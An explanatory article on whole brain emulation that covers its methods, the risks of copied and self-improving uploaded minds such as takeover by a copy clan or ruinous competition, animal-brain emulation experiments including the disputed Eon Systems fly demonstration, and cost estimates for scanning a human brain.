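# Whole brain emulation and the risks of copied, self-improving minds

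## What whole brain emulation is and why copied minds could be dangerous

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for reproducing a particular brain in software. The name also refers to the field of research that pursues it. Fiction writers and journalists usually call the technology "mind uploading". *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes the basic idea as scanning a brain's structure in detail and building a model so faithful that, on suitable hardware, it behaves in essentially the same way as the original.

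An emulation is a single running copy of a person's brain in software. The person whose brain was scanned is the founder, and all emulations descended from one founder form a copy clan. No human emulation exists. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. Researchers have built models of worm, fish and fly brains, but all of them lack something that Schons counts as essential in *Building Brains on a Computer*.

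People worry about whole brain emulation, though the technology is remote, because an emulation would be software. Anyone with the right access could copy it, run it at ten times the natural pace of a brain, or restore it to an earlier state, none of which can be done with a living brain. One scanned person could therefore become a workforce or an army.

Sandberg and Bostrom trace the idea to J. D. Bernal, who imagined in 1929 that people would replace their brain cells with synthetic parts. Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) gave general readers a technical picture of the process, with software taking over from a conscious brain neuron by neuron. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson asked how copyable workers would affect wages and population. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) listed takeover by an uploaded mind among the threats to humanity's future.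 The engineering and the risks have mostly been discussed in separate documents. The 2008 roadmap grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford that deliberately left ethics and economics aside, and Zanichelli and colleagues leave them aside too.

### From a brain to a running program

Sandberg and Bostrom divide the work into scanning a brain, interpreting the scan and simulating the result.

Every scanning method now in sight destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one, usually with an electron microscope. Sandberg and Bostrom looked for non-destructive methods and found that only magnetic resonance imaging could meet the requirements even in principle. But in living tissue, the drift of water molecules limits its resolution to about 7.7 micrometres, which is far too coarse to show a synapse, the junction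 where one neuron signals to another.

Interpretation turns the photographs into a model. Image-processing software follows each neuron from section to section, finds the synapses, identifies cell types and estimates how strongly each connection acts. Dead tissue shows which neurons connect but gives much poorer evidence of how they behave, so Zanichelli and colleagues treat recording activity in living brains as a separate core capability, needed both to set the model's parameters and to check its predictions.

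A computer runs the model by updating the state of every neuron from moment to moment according to the signals that neuron receives. It must also update the connections between neurons, since a brain learns by changing them. The emulation also needs some kind of body and surroundings. Hanson expected that an emulation with no link to the world would go mad or attempt suicide.

None of this requires a theory of intelligence. Hanson compares emulation to porting a program to a new kind of computer, which a programmer who understands the language can do without understanding the program. Sandberg and Bostrom say much the same, though they add that researchers would need some understanding of how the brain functions to know which data matter and to test the result. This matters for risk because people could create minds with human abilities without being able to explain how those minds work.

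Whole brain emulation also rests on an assumption that might be false, which Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. It holds that at some level of detail between the atom and the whole brain, everything finer stops affecting how the larger parts behave. Computers have this property, so one machine can emulate another by tracking its bits and ignoring its electric currents. If brains lack it, as turbulent fluids do, whole brain emulation is infeasible. In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants guessed that the level of detail needed lies somewhere between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks the concentrations of chemicals inside the neurons.

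### Matching the behaviour and matching its causes

A program can act like a person without working internally like one. Sandberg and Bostrom call a model a *simulation* if it matches a system's outward results, and an *emulation* if it also matches the internal causes of those results, at some chosen level of detail.

They state the distinction mathematically. Suppose inputs *I* change a system's internal state *x* according to a rule *f*, so that *x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)), and the system produces outputs *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*)). A model with its own state *X*, rule *F* and output function *G* simulates the system if it produces the same outputs from the same inputs, within a tolerance. It emulates the system if *F* is also the same rule as *f* when each state of the model is paired with a state of the original.

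Brains probably fail to meet the strict version, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny initial differences grow until the emulation and the original behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation would then do something the founder might well have done, though not necessarily exactly what the founder would have done.

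Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may reproduce the diarist's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

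The same gap would appear in any situation unlike those the person had faced before. No founder has ever lived as one of a thousand copies, or held power over everyone else alive, so the behaviour of a model that reproduces only a founder's past behaviour would be hard to predict in those situations. An emulation should do roughly what the founder would do, which is somewhat reassuring if the founder is a good person but not if power would have corrupted them.

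The argument about risk assumes that the software reproduces behaviour, but it mostly doesn't depend on whether an emulation would be conscious. An army of copies would be just as hard to resist if the copies felt nothing. Sandberg and Bostrom think that emulating a particular person well enough to fill their job or social role needs no strong metaphysical assumptions. Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, likewise observes that emulations, with or without mental states, could replace people in almost any mental work.

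### Copy, speed up, reset, edit

An operator copies an emulation by reading out its state and writing that state to another machine. Hanson notes that the two minds are identical at that moment, then diverge as their experiences differ. The copy keeps the original's skills. Sotala points out in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) that a person takes two or three decades to become productive, whereas the supply of digital minds depends mainly on how much hardware is available.

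An emulation's speed-up is how many times faster it runs than a biological brain. At a speed-up of 10, an emulation does ten days of thinking in one day. Sotala estimates that a mind running just 10% faster than its rival gains more than an extra month each year. The essay *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* raises the possibility that the owner of the hardware could also slow an emulation down to save money.

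A reset deletes a running emulation and replaces it with a fresh copy of an earlier saved state. Shulman describes how an employer could save a worker at a moment of peak alertness, start a copy of that state for each short job, then delete the copy when the job ends and give its computing power to the next one. He thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take under an hour, though it would mean deleting enormous numbers of short-lived emulations. Resets also undo changes of mind. A loyal guard who developed doubts, for example, would be replaced with a copy saved before the doubts arose. Frequent resets therefore limit how much experience can cause value drift, which is any change in what an emulation cares about, whether it comes from experience, editing or selection.

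Editing alters the emulated brain, for instance to mimic a drug, an operation or a genetic change. Shulman expects most edits to produce an impaired or mentally ill emulation. But editing becomes a serious prospect when combined with copying and deletion, because an experimenter could try different changes on thousands or millions of copies, test them all, keep only the best performer and use it as the starting point for the next round.

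Copying and speed-up multiply each other. A thousand copies running at 10 times human speed do 10,000 person-years of work in one calendar year, provided that they can divide the work among themselves. If each step of a task has to wait for the step before, the gain is only the factor of 10, because 999 of the copies have nothing to do. Most projects fall somewhere in between. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, states that if *n* workers can share a fraction *f* of a task, they finish it 1/((1−*f*) + *f*/*n*) times sooner than one worker would. Sotala applies it to the processors that run a single mind, but the arithmetic suits a team of copies equally well. Take a project that would occupy one person for 100 years:

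| Share of the work that copies can divide | Gain from 1,000 copies | Gain with tenfold speed-up added | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 | 10 years |
| 50% | 2 | 20 | 5 years |
| 90% | 9.9 | 99 | about 1 year |
| 99% | 91 | 910 | about 40 days |
| All | 1,000 | 10,000 | under 4 days |

Even these figures are generous, because they leave out the time taken by physical processes that run at their own pace, such as growing a cell culture or building a factory. Hanson expected early emulations to work mostly alongside ordinary people, on processes tuned to human speed, where a large speed-up might not be worth its cost. The figures also depend on a thousand copies of one person having a thousand different useful thoughts, and Hanson suspected that large families of copies would do worse in jobs that reward creativity.

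### Why change could come quickly

The best-known short explanation of why digital minds might transform the world quickly is Salamon and Shulman's 2011 talk, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*. Both then worked for what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which later released the recording (MIRI, 2014). They give four reasons, first for digital intelligence of any kind and then for emulations.

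If hardware accumulates for years while researchers struggle with the software, there could be enough of it to run billions of copies as soon as the software works. If computing power is the last obstacle instead, the first emulation would be expensive and its copies few. Salamon and Shulman guess that neuroscience is the most likely bottleneck, which would make a sudden jump more likely.

Their next reason is serial speed, since a digital mind can move to faster hardware whenever someone builds it. The third is easier coordination, because many copies of one individual should have fewer conflicts than the same number of strangers. This seems the least certain of the four reasons. Hanson thought that some families of copies might be very loyal while others fought constantly, and Sotala acknowledges that emulations might cooperate no better than people do now.

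The last reason is self-improvement. If human researchers can design a mind as able as themselves, that mind can do the same work, and so can its successors. An intelligence explosion is a process of this kind in which each round of improvement makes the next one faster or larger. Emulations start with a handicap because they copy the brain, which Salamon, who gave the talk, likened to "spaghetti code", software so tangled that nobody can safely change one part of it. But emulated researchers could instead design AI from scratch, and do it sooner than biological researchers would. Salamon and Shulman conclude that a world with emulations would be temporary. They also thought, tentatively, that passing through it would improve humanity's chances.

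### Bostrom's two dangers

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom imagines one upload that becomes better at thinking by running faster, using more computing resources or streamlining its own architecture. Beyond some point, each improvement helps the upload make the next. If this happens suddenly, the upload becomes superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any human in nearly every field, while everybody else remains at roughly human level. It could then invent powerful technologies and, if it wished, prevent anyone else from uploading, so the whole future might come to reflect the preferences of one selfish individual.

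This ends in what Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the top that can fend off every threat to its supremacy. An upload that achieved world domination would be a singleton. A democratic world republic would be one too, so a singleton need not be bad. But if it is bad, no neighbour remains to compete with it, invade it or take in its refugees.

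The story has two weak points. It requires one upload to pull ahead before rivals can adopt the same improvements, and it assumes that uploads arrive before human-level AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, places most of the value of emulation in an unlikely world where a global moratorium on AI gives emulation time to mature. But a takeover may not require a leap in intelligence. Salamon and Shulman suggest that a single clan could win control through the number of its copies, either economically or by hacking. Shulman adds that clans whose members accept deletion for a common cause, which he calls superorganisms, would be especially good at taking control.

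The other danger does not require anyone to intend harm. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) argues that a population of uploads might double in days or less. No economy grows that fast, so average income would fall towards the bare cost of staying in existence, and uploads that spent resources on anything unproductive would lose ground to those that did not. The paper describes two possible results. In one, uploads hand over more and more of their mental functions to specialised modules for arithmetic, language or decision-making, and those who prefer to do their own thinking are outcompeted. Eventually the economy keeps running with nobody conscious in it. In the other, the workers remain conscious but have given up humour, love, play and art for endless drab labour.

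Consciousness does matter here. Bostrom considers the first outcome a catastrophe because no one would be left to enjoy the wealth, although the competitive process would run the same way without consciousness.

Evolution has often favoured extravagance. Peacocks grow their tails, and people write poems, partly to advertise qualities that are hard to see directly. Bostrom doubts that this tendency would preserve much of value among uploads. Uploads reproduce without courtship, auditors could inspect a mind with less effort than it takes to advertise it through poetry, and plenty of extravagant display is worthless anyway. He concedes that human-like minds might still turn out to be the most efficient arrangement. He predicts neither outcome, and claims only that nobody has good grounds for confidence that evolution will keep producing things worth having.

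If competition does lead that way, the one remedy Bostrom sees is a singleton strong enough to control how minds reproduce and which of them prosper. Shulman thinks this involves a trade-off, because whatever helps emulations form a singleton lowers the risk of ruinous competition but raises the risk of permanent rule by a mind with objectionable values.

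## Experiments on animal brains: how faithful the copies are so far

Bostrom and Shulman both reason about emulations that think much like the people they were copied from. Nobody can yet test that assumption on a person, so the evidence comes from worms, flies, fish and mice. Most experiments start from a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. It shows how many synapses join any two neurons, but not how strongly each synapse acts, what state the animal was in, or how the connections change when the animal learns. Modellers have to measure, guess or train whatever the map omits, so a lifelike model animal is good evidence for emulation only if its behaviour comes from the map and not from what the modellers added.

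### The worm

In 1986, biologists published the wiring of *C. elegans*, a roundworm with 302 neurons. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons anticipates the complaint that nobody has built a convincing digital worm since.

The best-known attempt is OpenWorm, an international open-science project. *OpenWorm* (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014) describes a modular program that combines simulated neurons with a soft body in simulated fluid. By 2018, according to an overview also titled *OpenWorm*, the project had joined its neural model, c302, to its body model, Sibernetic. A 2026 review, *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, classes earlier models in the OpenWorm style as largely open-loop, meaning that the simulated neurons moved the body but the body's movements had little effect on what the neurons sensed.

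BAAIWorm, a newer model from a Chinese team, closes that loop. Its sensory neurons respond to simulated surroundings, its motor neurons contract simulated muscles, and the worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical. However, it includes only 136 of the 302 neurons. In *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions* (2024), Zhao and colleagues explain that their first version had the right structure but no realistic activity. They then optimised the strength of each connection, and even whether it excites or inhibits, rather than reading these off the map.

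A model tuned in this way shows that the worm's wiring can produce wormlike crawling, but not that a living worm uses the same settings. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that recordings of neural activity often contain too little information to identify a single set of them. Living worms also explore, feed in groups and learn to associate smells with experiences. Schons judges the behaviour of both model worms to be limited and often inaccurate.

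### How a fly connectome became a running model

The fruit fly has several hundred times as many neurons as the worm, but the fly models are better tested. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 neurons from FlyWire, a connectome of an adult female fly's brain. They set the strength of each connection by the number of synapses between the two neurons. To decide whether each neuron excites or inhibits its neighbours, they used software predictions, made from the microscope images, of which neurotransmitter the neuron releases.

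They then treated every neuron as an identical "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit, which adds up its inputs, slowly loses charge, and fires when its voltage *v* crosses a threshold. Two equations govern it:

*T* d*v*/d*t* = *g* − (*v* − *V*), and *τ* d*g*/d*t* = −*g*.

Here *V* is the resting voltage of −52 millivolts, *g* is the input now acting on the neuron, and *T* and *τ* are 20 and 5 milliseconds. When a neighbour fires, *g* rises by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between the two neurons if the neighbour is excitatory, and falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory. The neuron fires when its voltage reaches −45 millivolts, then returns to rest. With these values, about 160 excitatory synapses must act at the same instant to make a resting neuron fire. The team left only the 0.275 figure free to adjust and took all the others from earlier work on flies.

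The model has no activity without input because every neuron's resting rate is zero. The team therefore made the sugar-sensing neurons fire, at rates from 10 to 200 times a second, and recorded which other neurons responded. At the highest rate, 455 did, including MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. MN9 responded to sugar in every simulation with the real wiring, but in only 1 of 100 when the team shuffled the connection strengths at random.

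To test the model against living animals, the team bred flies in which light activates a single type of neuron, and watched whether the proboscis extended. They tested 106 types of neuron this way. The model had predicted that 11 of them would trigger the movement, and 10 did. Four of the 95 types that it predicted would have no effect also triggered it.

Some of the other tests are more impressive, because the model's predictions differed from what a biologist might have expected. Earlier work had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e helps attract flies to weak salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, but not enough to stop flies from eating a strong sugar solution, and experiments on living flies confirmed both predictions. In the circuit for cleaning the antennae, a class of touch neuron makes 78 synapses onto a key grooming neuron, but the model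 predicted that the grooming neuron would hardly respond, and imaging confirmed this.

Some of the model's failures seem to come from what it leaves out. A cell type called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, apparently by silencing another inhibitory neuron. The model misses this effect because its neurons don't fire at rest, so there is no activity to silence. Another type, Usnea, seems to work through neuropeptides, signalling molecules that the model omits. Shiu and colleagues warn that the model will do badly wherever the brain relies on neuromodulation, chemical signals that change how neurons respond. Hunger and arousal depend largely on these signals, so the 2024 model is weakest on the brain functions that most resemble mood.

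### The Eon Systems demonstration

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu now works, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off itself, and eats. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, the company's chief executive, Andregg (2026), called it "a real uploaded animal". Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes the work much more modestly, as an integration of existing models.

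The program runs in steps of 15 milliseconds. When sugar or dust touches the simulated body, the program activates the matching sensory neurons in the 2024 brain model and lets activity spread. It then reads a few output neurons, most of them descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain towards the body, and translates their firing into an instruction such as "walk", "turn" or "groom". Controllers built into the body carry out the instruction, and the next step begins with what the fly now senses.

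| Part of the demonstration | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Spread of activity through the brain | The FlyWire connectome, run as the 2024 model |
| How far each output neuron moves the fly | Eon's engineers chose the values by hand |
| Leg movements in walking and grooming | Controllers from an existing body model, trained to imitate real flies |
| Visual activity shown on screen | A separate model of the visual system, trained on a task, with little effect on behaviour |
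| Nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord | Missing |

Eon Systems called the visual activity "decorative". It acknowledged that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing, and that the demonstration does not prove structure alone is enough to recover a fly's whole range of behaviour. Andregg also said that the simulated fly could not form long-term memories.

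Critics focused on the virtual fly's body. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, by the Carboncopies Foundation, which campaigns for rigorous standards in brain emulation, argues that a body that can already balance and walk will turn almost any signal into convincing steps, even random output. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* makes the same point, arguing that a simple script telling the fly to groom when it meets dust, feed when it meets sugar, and otherwise walk forward would produce much the same video. The Carboncopies Foundation wants emulations judged on whether their internal activity matches the animal's, and asks whether the virtual fly has a real fly's internal compass or the memories of any particular fly.

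Andregg replied in an interview with The Verge that there are levels of uploading. Preserving Hope argues that, by that standard, the 2024 model would already have been a partial upload, as would any model built on anatomical wiring, so the word "upload" would mean little.

The critics are right about the video, but their argument doesn't apply to the 2024 laboratory tests, because those tests involved no simulated body that could have hidden the brain model's mistakes.

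### What the 91% and 95% measure

Andregg wrote that the uploaded fly had "91% behavior accuracy". The reporter for The Verge, who had studied animal behaviour for a master's degree, could not work out what that meant. Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross, in a post excerpted in Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload*, credited the 2024 model with predicting motor behaviour at 95% accuracy. *Researchers upload model of fly's brain to Matrix* (2026), a press report reprinted by ISPR, gave the 95% figure as accuracy on the behaviour of "the simulated fly", although the 2024 model did not include a body.

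Shiu and colleagues checked 164 of the model's predictions in real flies and found that 91% were correct. Nearly two-thirds of those predictions came from the screen of 106 cell types, most of which have no effect on the proboscis, so predicting no effect is usually right. Without the screen, 84% of the predictions were correct.

The 95% figure probably comes from the screen alone. The model was right about 101 of 106 cell types, 10 that move the proboscis and 91 that don't. But only 14 types moved it at all, so a model that always predicted "no" would have been right about 92 of the 106, or 87%. The more informative result is that the model found 10 of the 14 with one false positive, which is good for a program with one adjustable number. But this result measures the effects of switching on particular neurons, not how closely a virtual fly behaves like a real one.

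### Flies with a nerve cord

In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn the brain's commands into coordinated leg movements. Two newer connectomes include these neurons, one from a female (called BANC) and one from a male. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) reported in September that the male connectome has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections, making it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. With either map, modellers can trace a signal from the senses to the motor neurons within one animal.

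Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, ran BANC inside a simulated body without training it. Fixed rules turned odours into sensory firing and the firing of leg motor neurons into steps. The simulated fly reached 95% of 32 odour sources, a figure unrelated to Eon's. When the team rewired the network so that each neuron kept the same number of connections but had different partners, the fly reached only 18%. Its success therefore seemed to depend on the real wiring. Eon's video had included no such comparison.

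A month later Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt the experiment and traced its success to one of the hand-written rules, which slows the legs on the side where the odour is stronger. This is enough to steer a fly towards the odour. The network contributes only a single number to the steering, which sets the strength and direction of that rule. When Muñoz Arias fixed the number at +1, the fly found 23.5 sources with its real wiring, 22.9 with shuffled wiring, and 24.8 with much of its centre for learning about smells disabled. With the rule switched off, it did no better than a random walk. The rebuild was imperfect, since its intact fly reached 22.8 sources where the original reached 30.25, but the results still make it hard to describe the fly as navigating by its connectome.

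Muñoz Arias also mentions a starker case, in which a worm's connectome steered a fly's body through a trained decoder.

The same study gives the clearest account so far of what the wiring can do on its own. Muñoz Arias ran both the female and the male connectome in simulated bodies. In both, sugar on the mouthparts made the proboscis extend, and the legs resisted a push. The leg reflex still worked in 39 of 40 tests that replaced the fly's own muscles with different artificial muscles and motors. Neither connectome could walk on six legs, hold the body upright or stay stable in the air. Muñoz Arias had to add engineered controllers for these tasks, which the connectome could command but not replace. The connectomes may have failed partly because they lacked real synaptic strengths, neuromodulation, and the direct electrical junctions between neurons, which connectomes mostly don't record.

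### Fish and mice

Fly modellers compare the wiring of one animal with the behaviour of others. To learn how wiring produces activity, they would rather have both from the same animal, but Zanichelli and colleagues describe such datasets as exceptionally rare. The zebrafish larva is the most promising source because it is transparent, so researchers can record the activity of most of its roughly 100,000 neurons under a microscope. Januszewski and Jain report a preliminary release of Fish Fire&Wire, a dataset that combines whole-brain activity and wiring from one larva. An earlier benchmark, ZAPBench, tests how well programs predict the future activity of more than 70,000 zebrafish neurons from their past activity.

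Working models of the zebrafish are narrower. One, simZFish, reproduces how a larva moves in response to what it sees, and its builders have tried it in a swimming robot.

Emulation of a mouse brain is much further off. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, and the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, reported in May 2026 that scientists had models of certain regions, such as a column of visual cortex with 230,000 neurons, or about 0.3% of the brain. The largest piece of rodent brain imaged for wiring measures about one cubic millimetre, according to Schons, so modellers must make assumptions about many of the connections. Recordings that distinguish single neurons cover at most about 2% of a mouse's brain, and Schons thinks that robust recording of the whole brain may not arrive until late this century, if ever.

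The Allen Institute estimates that full emulations of the zebrafish and the fruit fly will take three to eight years. Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. To do this, it would need a complete mouse connectome, which doesn't exist, and a reliable way to infer what neurons do from how they look, which Zanichelli and colleagues consider an unsolved problem.

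### Frozen connections

In the 2024 model, and in the Eon fly built on it, the strength of every connection is fixed, so experience never changes how the virtual fly reacts to sugar. Living brains learn and remember through plasticity, which is change in neurons and their connections. Schons proposes a scale of biological accuracy on which wiring taken from real tissue belongs to the level of faithful emulation, while fixed connections belong to the lowest level, alongside language models.

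Of the gaps between these models and real brains, the lack of plasticity matters most for risk. A human emulation with frozen connections might remember its founder's childhood and hold a sensible conversation, but it couldn't learn a new trade or remember the next day what it had discovered. A million copies would have the same limitation. An intelligence explosion requires researchers who learn, so anyone who wants useful emulations will have to add plasticity, and the rules of that plasticity will then determine what the emulations become.

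Minnick and colleagues have begun to model how flies learn, and their results show how easily learning can go wrong. Each smell activates a small set of the neurons called Kenyon cells. If something bad happens at the same time, dopamine weakens the active cells' output synapses, and the fly learns to avoid that smell. This works only if different smells activate different cells. In real flies, a smell activates 5 to 10% of Kenyon cells. In the model, with synapses exactly as mapped, each of two test smells activated 68%, and the most active cells were nearly the same for both. Training the model on one smell therefore weakened its response to the other by the same amount.

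The team then reduced one class of synapse, several steps before the place where learning happens, to 15% of its original strength. A typical smell now activated about 7% of the Kenyon cells. Training on one smell still weakened the response to a second smell, detected by entirely different receptors, but only by 13 to 28% as much, depending on how hard the team trained the model. With the same learning rule but the original synapse strength, the weakening had spread to smells in general.

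A human emulation could go wrong in a similar way and still be recognisable as its founder. The scanned connections would already hold the founder's memories, vocabulary and habits, so the emulation would talk like the founder and know the names of the founder's children. An error in the rules for changing those connections would show up only gradually, in what the emulation learned from then on.

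A textbook learning rule illustrates the effect. Suppose a brain keeps an estimate *E* of what a gamble is worth, and after each try changes it by *a*(*r* − *E*), where *r* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *a* is the learning rate. If the odds are even, *E* settles around 0.50. But if the emulation's builders mistakenly made the learning rate 20% lower for losses than for wins, *E* would settle around 1/(1 + 0.8), or 0.56. The founder would then decline the gamble at a price of 0.53, while the emulation would accept it. With a learning rate of 1%, the shift takes a few hundred tries to develop, so an interview on the emulation's first day would miss it. A reset would remove the error's effects, but also everything useful that the emulation had learned since the save. Because every copy would run on the same faulty rule, a whole clan of copies would tend to become reckless.

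An emulation's temperament could change without any learning. Neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin affect how readily a person becomes anxious, angry or bored, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that models still largely omit neuromodulation. An emulation with a slightly wrong baseline might hold all of its founder's opinions but be much less patient. No experiment has produced such an emulation, but a check of memory and conversation would probably miss errors of this kind, and they would matter a great deal in anyone with power.

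### From a typical fly to a particular one

Individual fruit flies behave differently enough that Schons writes of their "personalities". No one has shown that any of the models described here reproduces the personality of the animal it came from. FlyWire records the wiring of one female, but Shiu and colleagues tested their predictions on other flies, bred for the purpose, so even a perfect score would have shown only that the model behaves like a typical fly.

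The female and male connectomes that Muñoz Arias compared behaved differently. When a dark disc loomed at the fly, the male's network signalled take-off every time and the female's never did. Small balancing organs called halteres drove the male's flight muscles strongly enough to lift it, but not the female's, where the relevant pathways were 4 to 20 times weaker. These might be real differences between the two animals or mistakes in reconstruction, since part of the female's visual system is certainly incomplete in the data. Muñoz Arias notes that one animal of each sex is not enough to tell which, and the original flies cannot be tested because the scanning destroyed them.

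In a better experiment, researchers would train a fly to avoid a smell that most flies like, map its brain, and test whether the model avoids the smell too. None of these projects has done that. The equivalent test for a human founder would have to cover honesty, patience and judgement under pressure. Schons considers it wholly unclear how accurate an emulation must be to preserve a person's identity.

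## Engineering estimates: the cost of scanning a person and running fast copies

The cost of an emulation depends on how much detail it must reproduce. Nobody knows how much that is, so estimates vary enormously. With present equipment, scanning one person would cost between a few billion and several trillion dollars, and each copy would then cost roughly $40,000 an hour to run.

Sandberg and Bostrom made the first detailed estimates in their 2008 roadmap, which are now mostly of historical interest. Zanichelli and colleagues updated them in 2025, and Schons turned the findings into budgets in a companion article. The 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition uses the 2025 figures to estimate how many copies the world's chips could run, and at what speed. Its author did much of the arithmetic with an AI model and calls it rough, so the main steps are worth checking.

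### Imaging a whole brain

A human brain contains about 86 billion neurons and roughly 170 trillion synapses in 1,200 cubic centimetres. The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are about 50 nanometres wide. To trace them and find the synapses, researchers want voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres across, and the memo assumes about 15. Halving the width of a voxel multiplies the number of voxels by eight.

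The fastest electron microscopes split their beam into 91 and record up to 200 million voxels a second, allowing for downtime. A human brain contains 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels at a resolution of 10 nanometres, so one microscope would need about 190,000 years to scan it. At 15 nanometres, it would need about 56,000 years.

The memo puts the cost of such a scan at around $100 billion, which looks low. If each microscope lasts four years, the 10-nanometre scan takes 48,000 of them, so $100 billion allows about $2 million per microscope, including maintenance. Zanichelli and colleagues give a range of $0.5 million to $10 million for the purchase alone, and about as much again for maintenance. They also report running costs of $1,000 to $5,000 an hour, which would bring the total to between $1.7 trillion and $8 trillion. Mass production would surely reduce that, but the $100 billion figure already assumes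 most of the reduction.

Expansion microscopy might be much cheaper. An ordinary light microscope cannot distinguish objects closer together than about 250 nanometres, so researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells in water and pulls everything in it apart by the same factor. If the tissue expands 16-fold in each direction, the microscope can distinguish objects originally 16 nanometres apart. A whole brain would swell to about five cubic metres.

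The technique also lets researchers label chosen proteins, including receptors and those that form the direct electrical junctions missing from most connectomes. Electron microscopes show shapes in grey but very little chemistry. But labelling many proteins takes several rounds of staining, and researchers must image the tissue again in each round.

Expansion microscopy is still slow. In 2025 a method called LICONN imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres of mouse brain in 6.5 hours, and at that rate one microscope would need about 900,000 years to image a human brain. Another kind of light microscope already records voxels 56 times faster, but too coarsely to trace every neuron. The memo assumes engineers will combine that microscope's speed with LICONN's resolution.

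| Method | Years of work for one microscope | Microscopes needed to finish in four years | Cost of the microscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy, 10 nm voxels | 190,000 | 48,000 | $48 billion to $950 billion, with maintenance |
| Expansion microscopy as demonstrated | 900,000 | 220,000 | about $70 billion, at $300,000 each |
| Expansion microscopy with faster optics | 16,000 | 4,000 | $0.7 billion to $1 billion |

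The memo's own estimate for the last method is about $4 billion, because it assumes 16,000 microscopes finishing in one year. Staff would add to this cost. If technicians cut the brain into 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre and spent an hour and a half on each, the work would take 1.8 million hours, or about a year for a thousand people working full time.

### Why the founder's brain does not survive

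Electron microscopy and expansion microscopy both have to destroy the tissue they image. An electron microscope can image only a thin section or the surface of a block, so researchers have to cut up the brain. Expansion microscopy requires chemicals that break down the tissue's protein structure so that it stretches evenly. X-rays can image several cubic millimetres at a resolution close to 30 nanometres without slicing, but the dose damages tissue, and researchers use them on brains that are already dead and fixed.

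A gentler instrument would still have to get about 2 petabytes (2 million gigabytes) of data out of each brain, assuming the memo's figure of 100 bits per synapse. No known signal could carry that much detail out of a living skull without harming the brain, and according to the memo, even a superintelligence probably wouldn't find one.

The team therefore gets one attempt per founder. If it later discovers that a receptor it didn't label affects how people learn, it cannot go back and measure that receptor. It can compare the emulation with the living founder only through tests and recordings made before the scan. The memo predicts that any careful project will first scan and emulate at least one whole mouse, and probably several.

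### From images to wiring

At two bytes per voxel, the 10-nanometre scan produces 2.4 zettabytes of images, about 15% of the world's estimated storage capacity in 2025. Compression can already shrink such images 128-fold without spoiling the reconstruction, which leaves about 19 exabytes, an amount the largest data centres could hold. An operator would copy only the finished description of the brain, which at 2 petabytes is about a millionth the size of the raw images.

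Checking the wiring is harder, because people must correct the tracing software's mistakes. In one cubic millimetre of human cortex, this took experts more than 3.5 hours per neuron. At that rate, a whole brain would take 300 billion hours. PATHFINDER, a Google system, has sped up proofreading 84-fold on mouse tissue. The same gain on a human brain would still leave 3.6 billion hours of work, costing $36 billion at the $10 an hour that Zanichelli and colleagues assume for outsourced proofreaders. For rodents, proofreading alone now costs about $1,000 per neuron. Schons calculates that the full cost per neuron must fall to one cent for a human wiring diagram to cost $1 billion.

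Another approach gives every neuron its own combination of marker proteins, so software can match separated pieces of the same cell. But the neurons must make those proteins while alive, so the founder would have to be infected with a gene-carrying virus before death. The best virus for the purpose reaches only 5 to 20% of brain cells.

Schons estimates that the first human wiring diagram would cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices, and later ones tens of billions. In the same article, he estimates tens of billions for the first complete human emulation, although an emulation should cost more than its wiring diagram. He calls this second estimate optimistic, and presumably expects prices to fall by then. It is for a generic human brain built from many people's data, with no attempt to preserve anyone's memories or personality.

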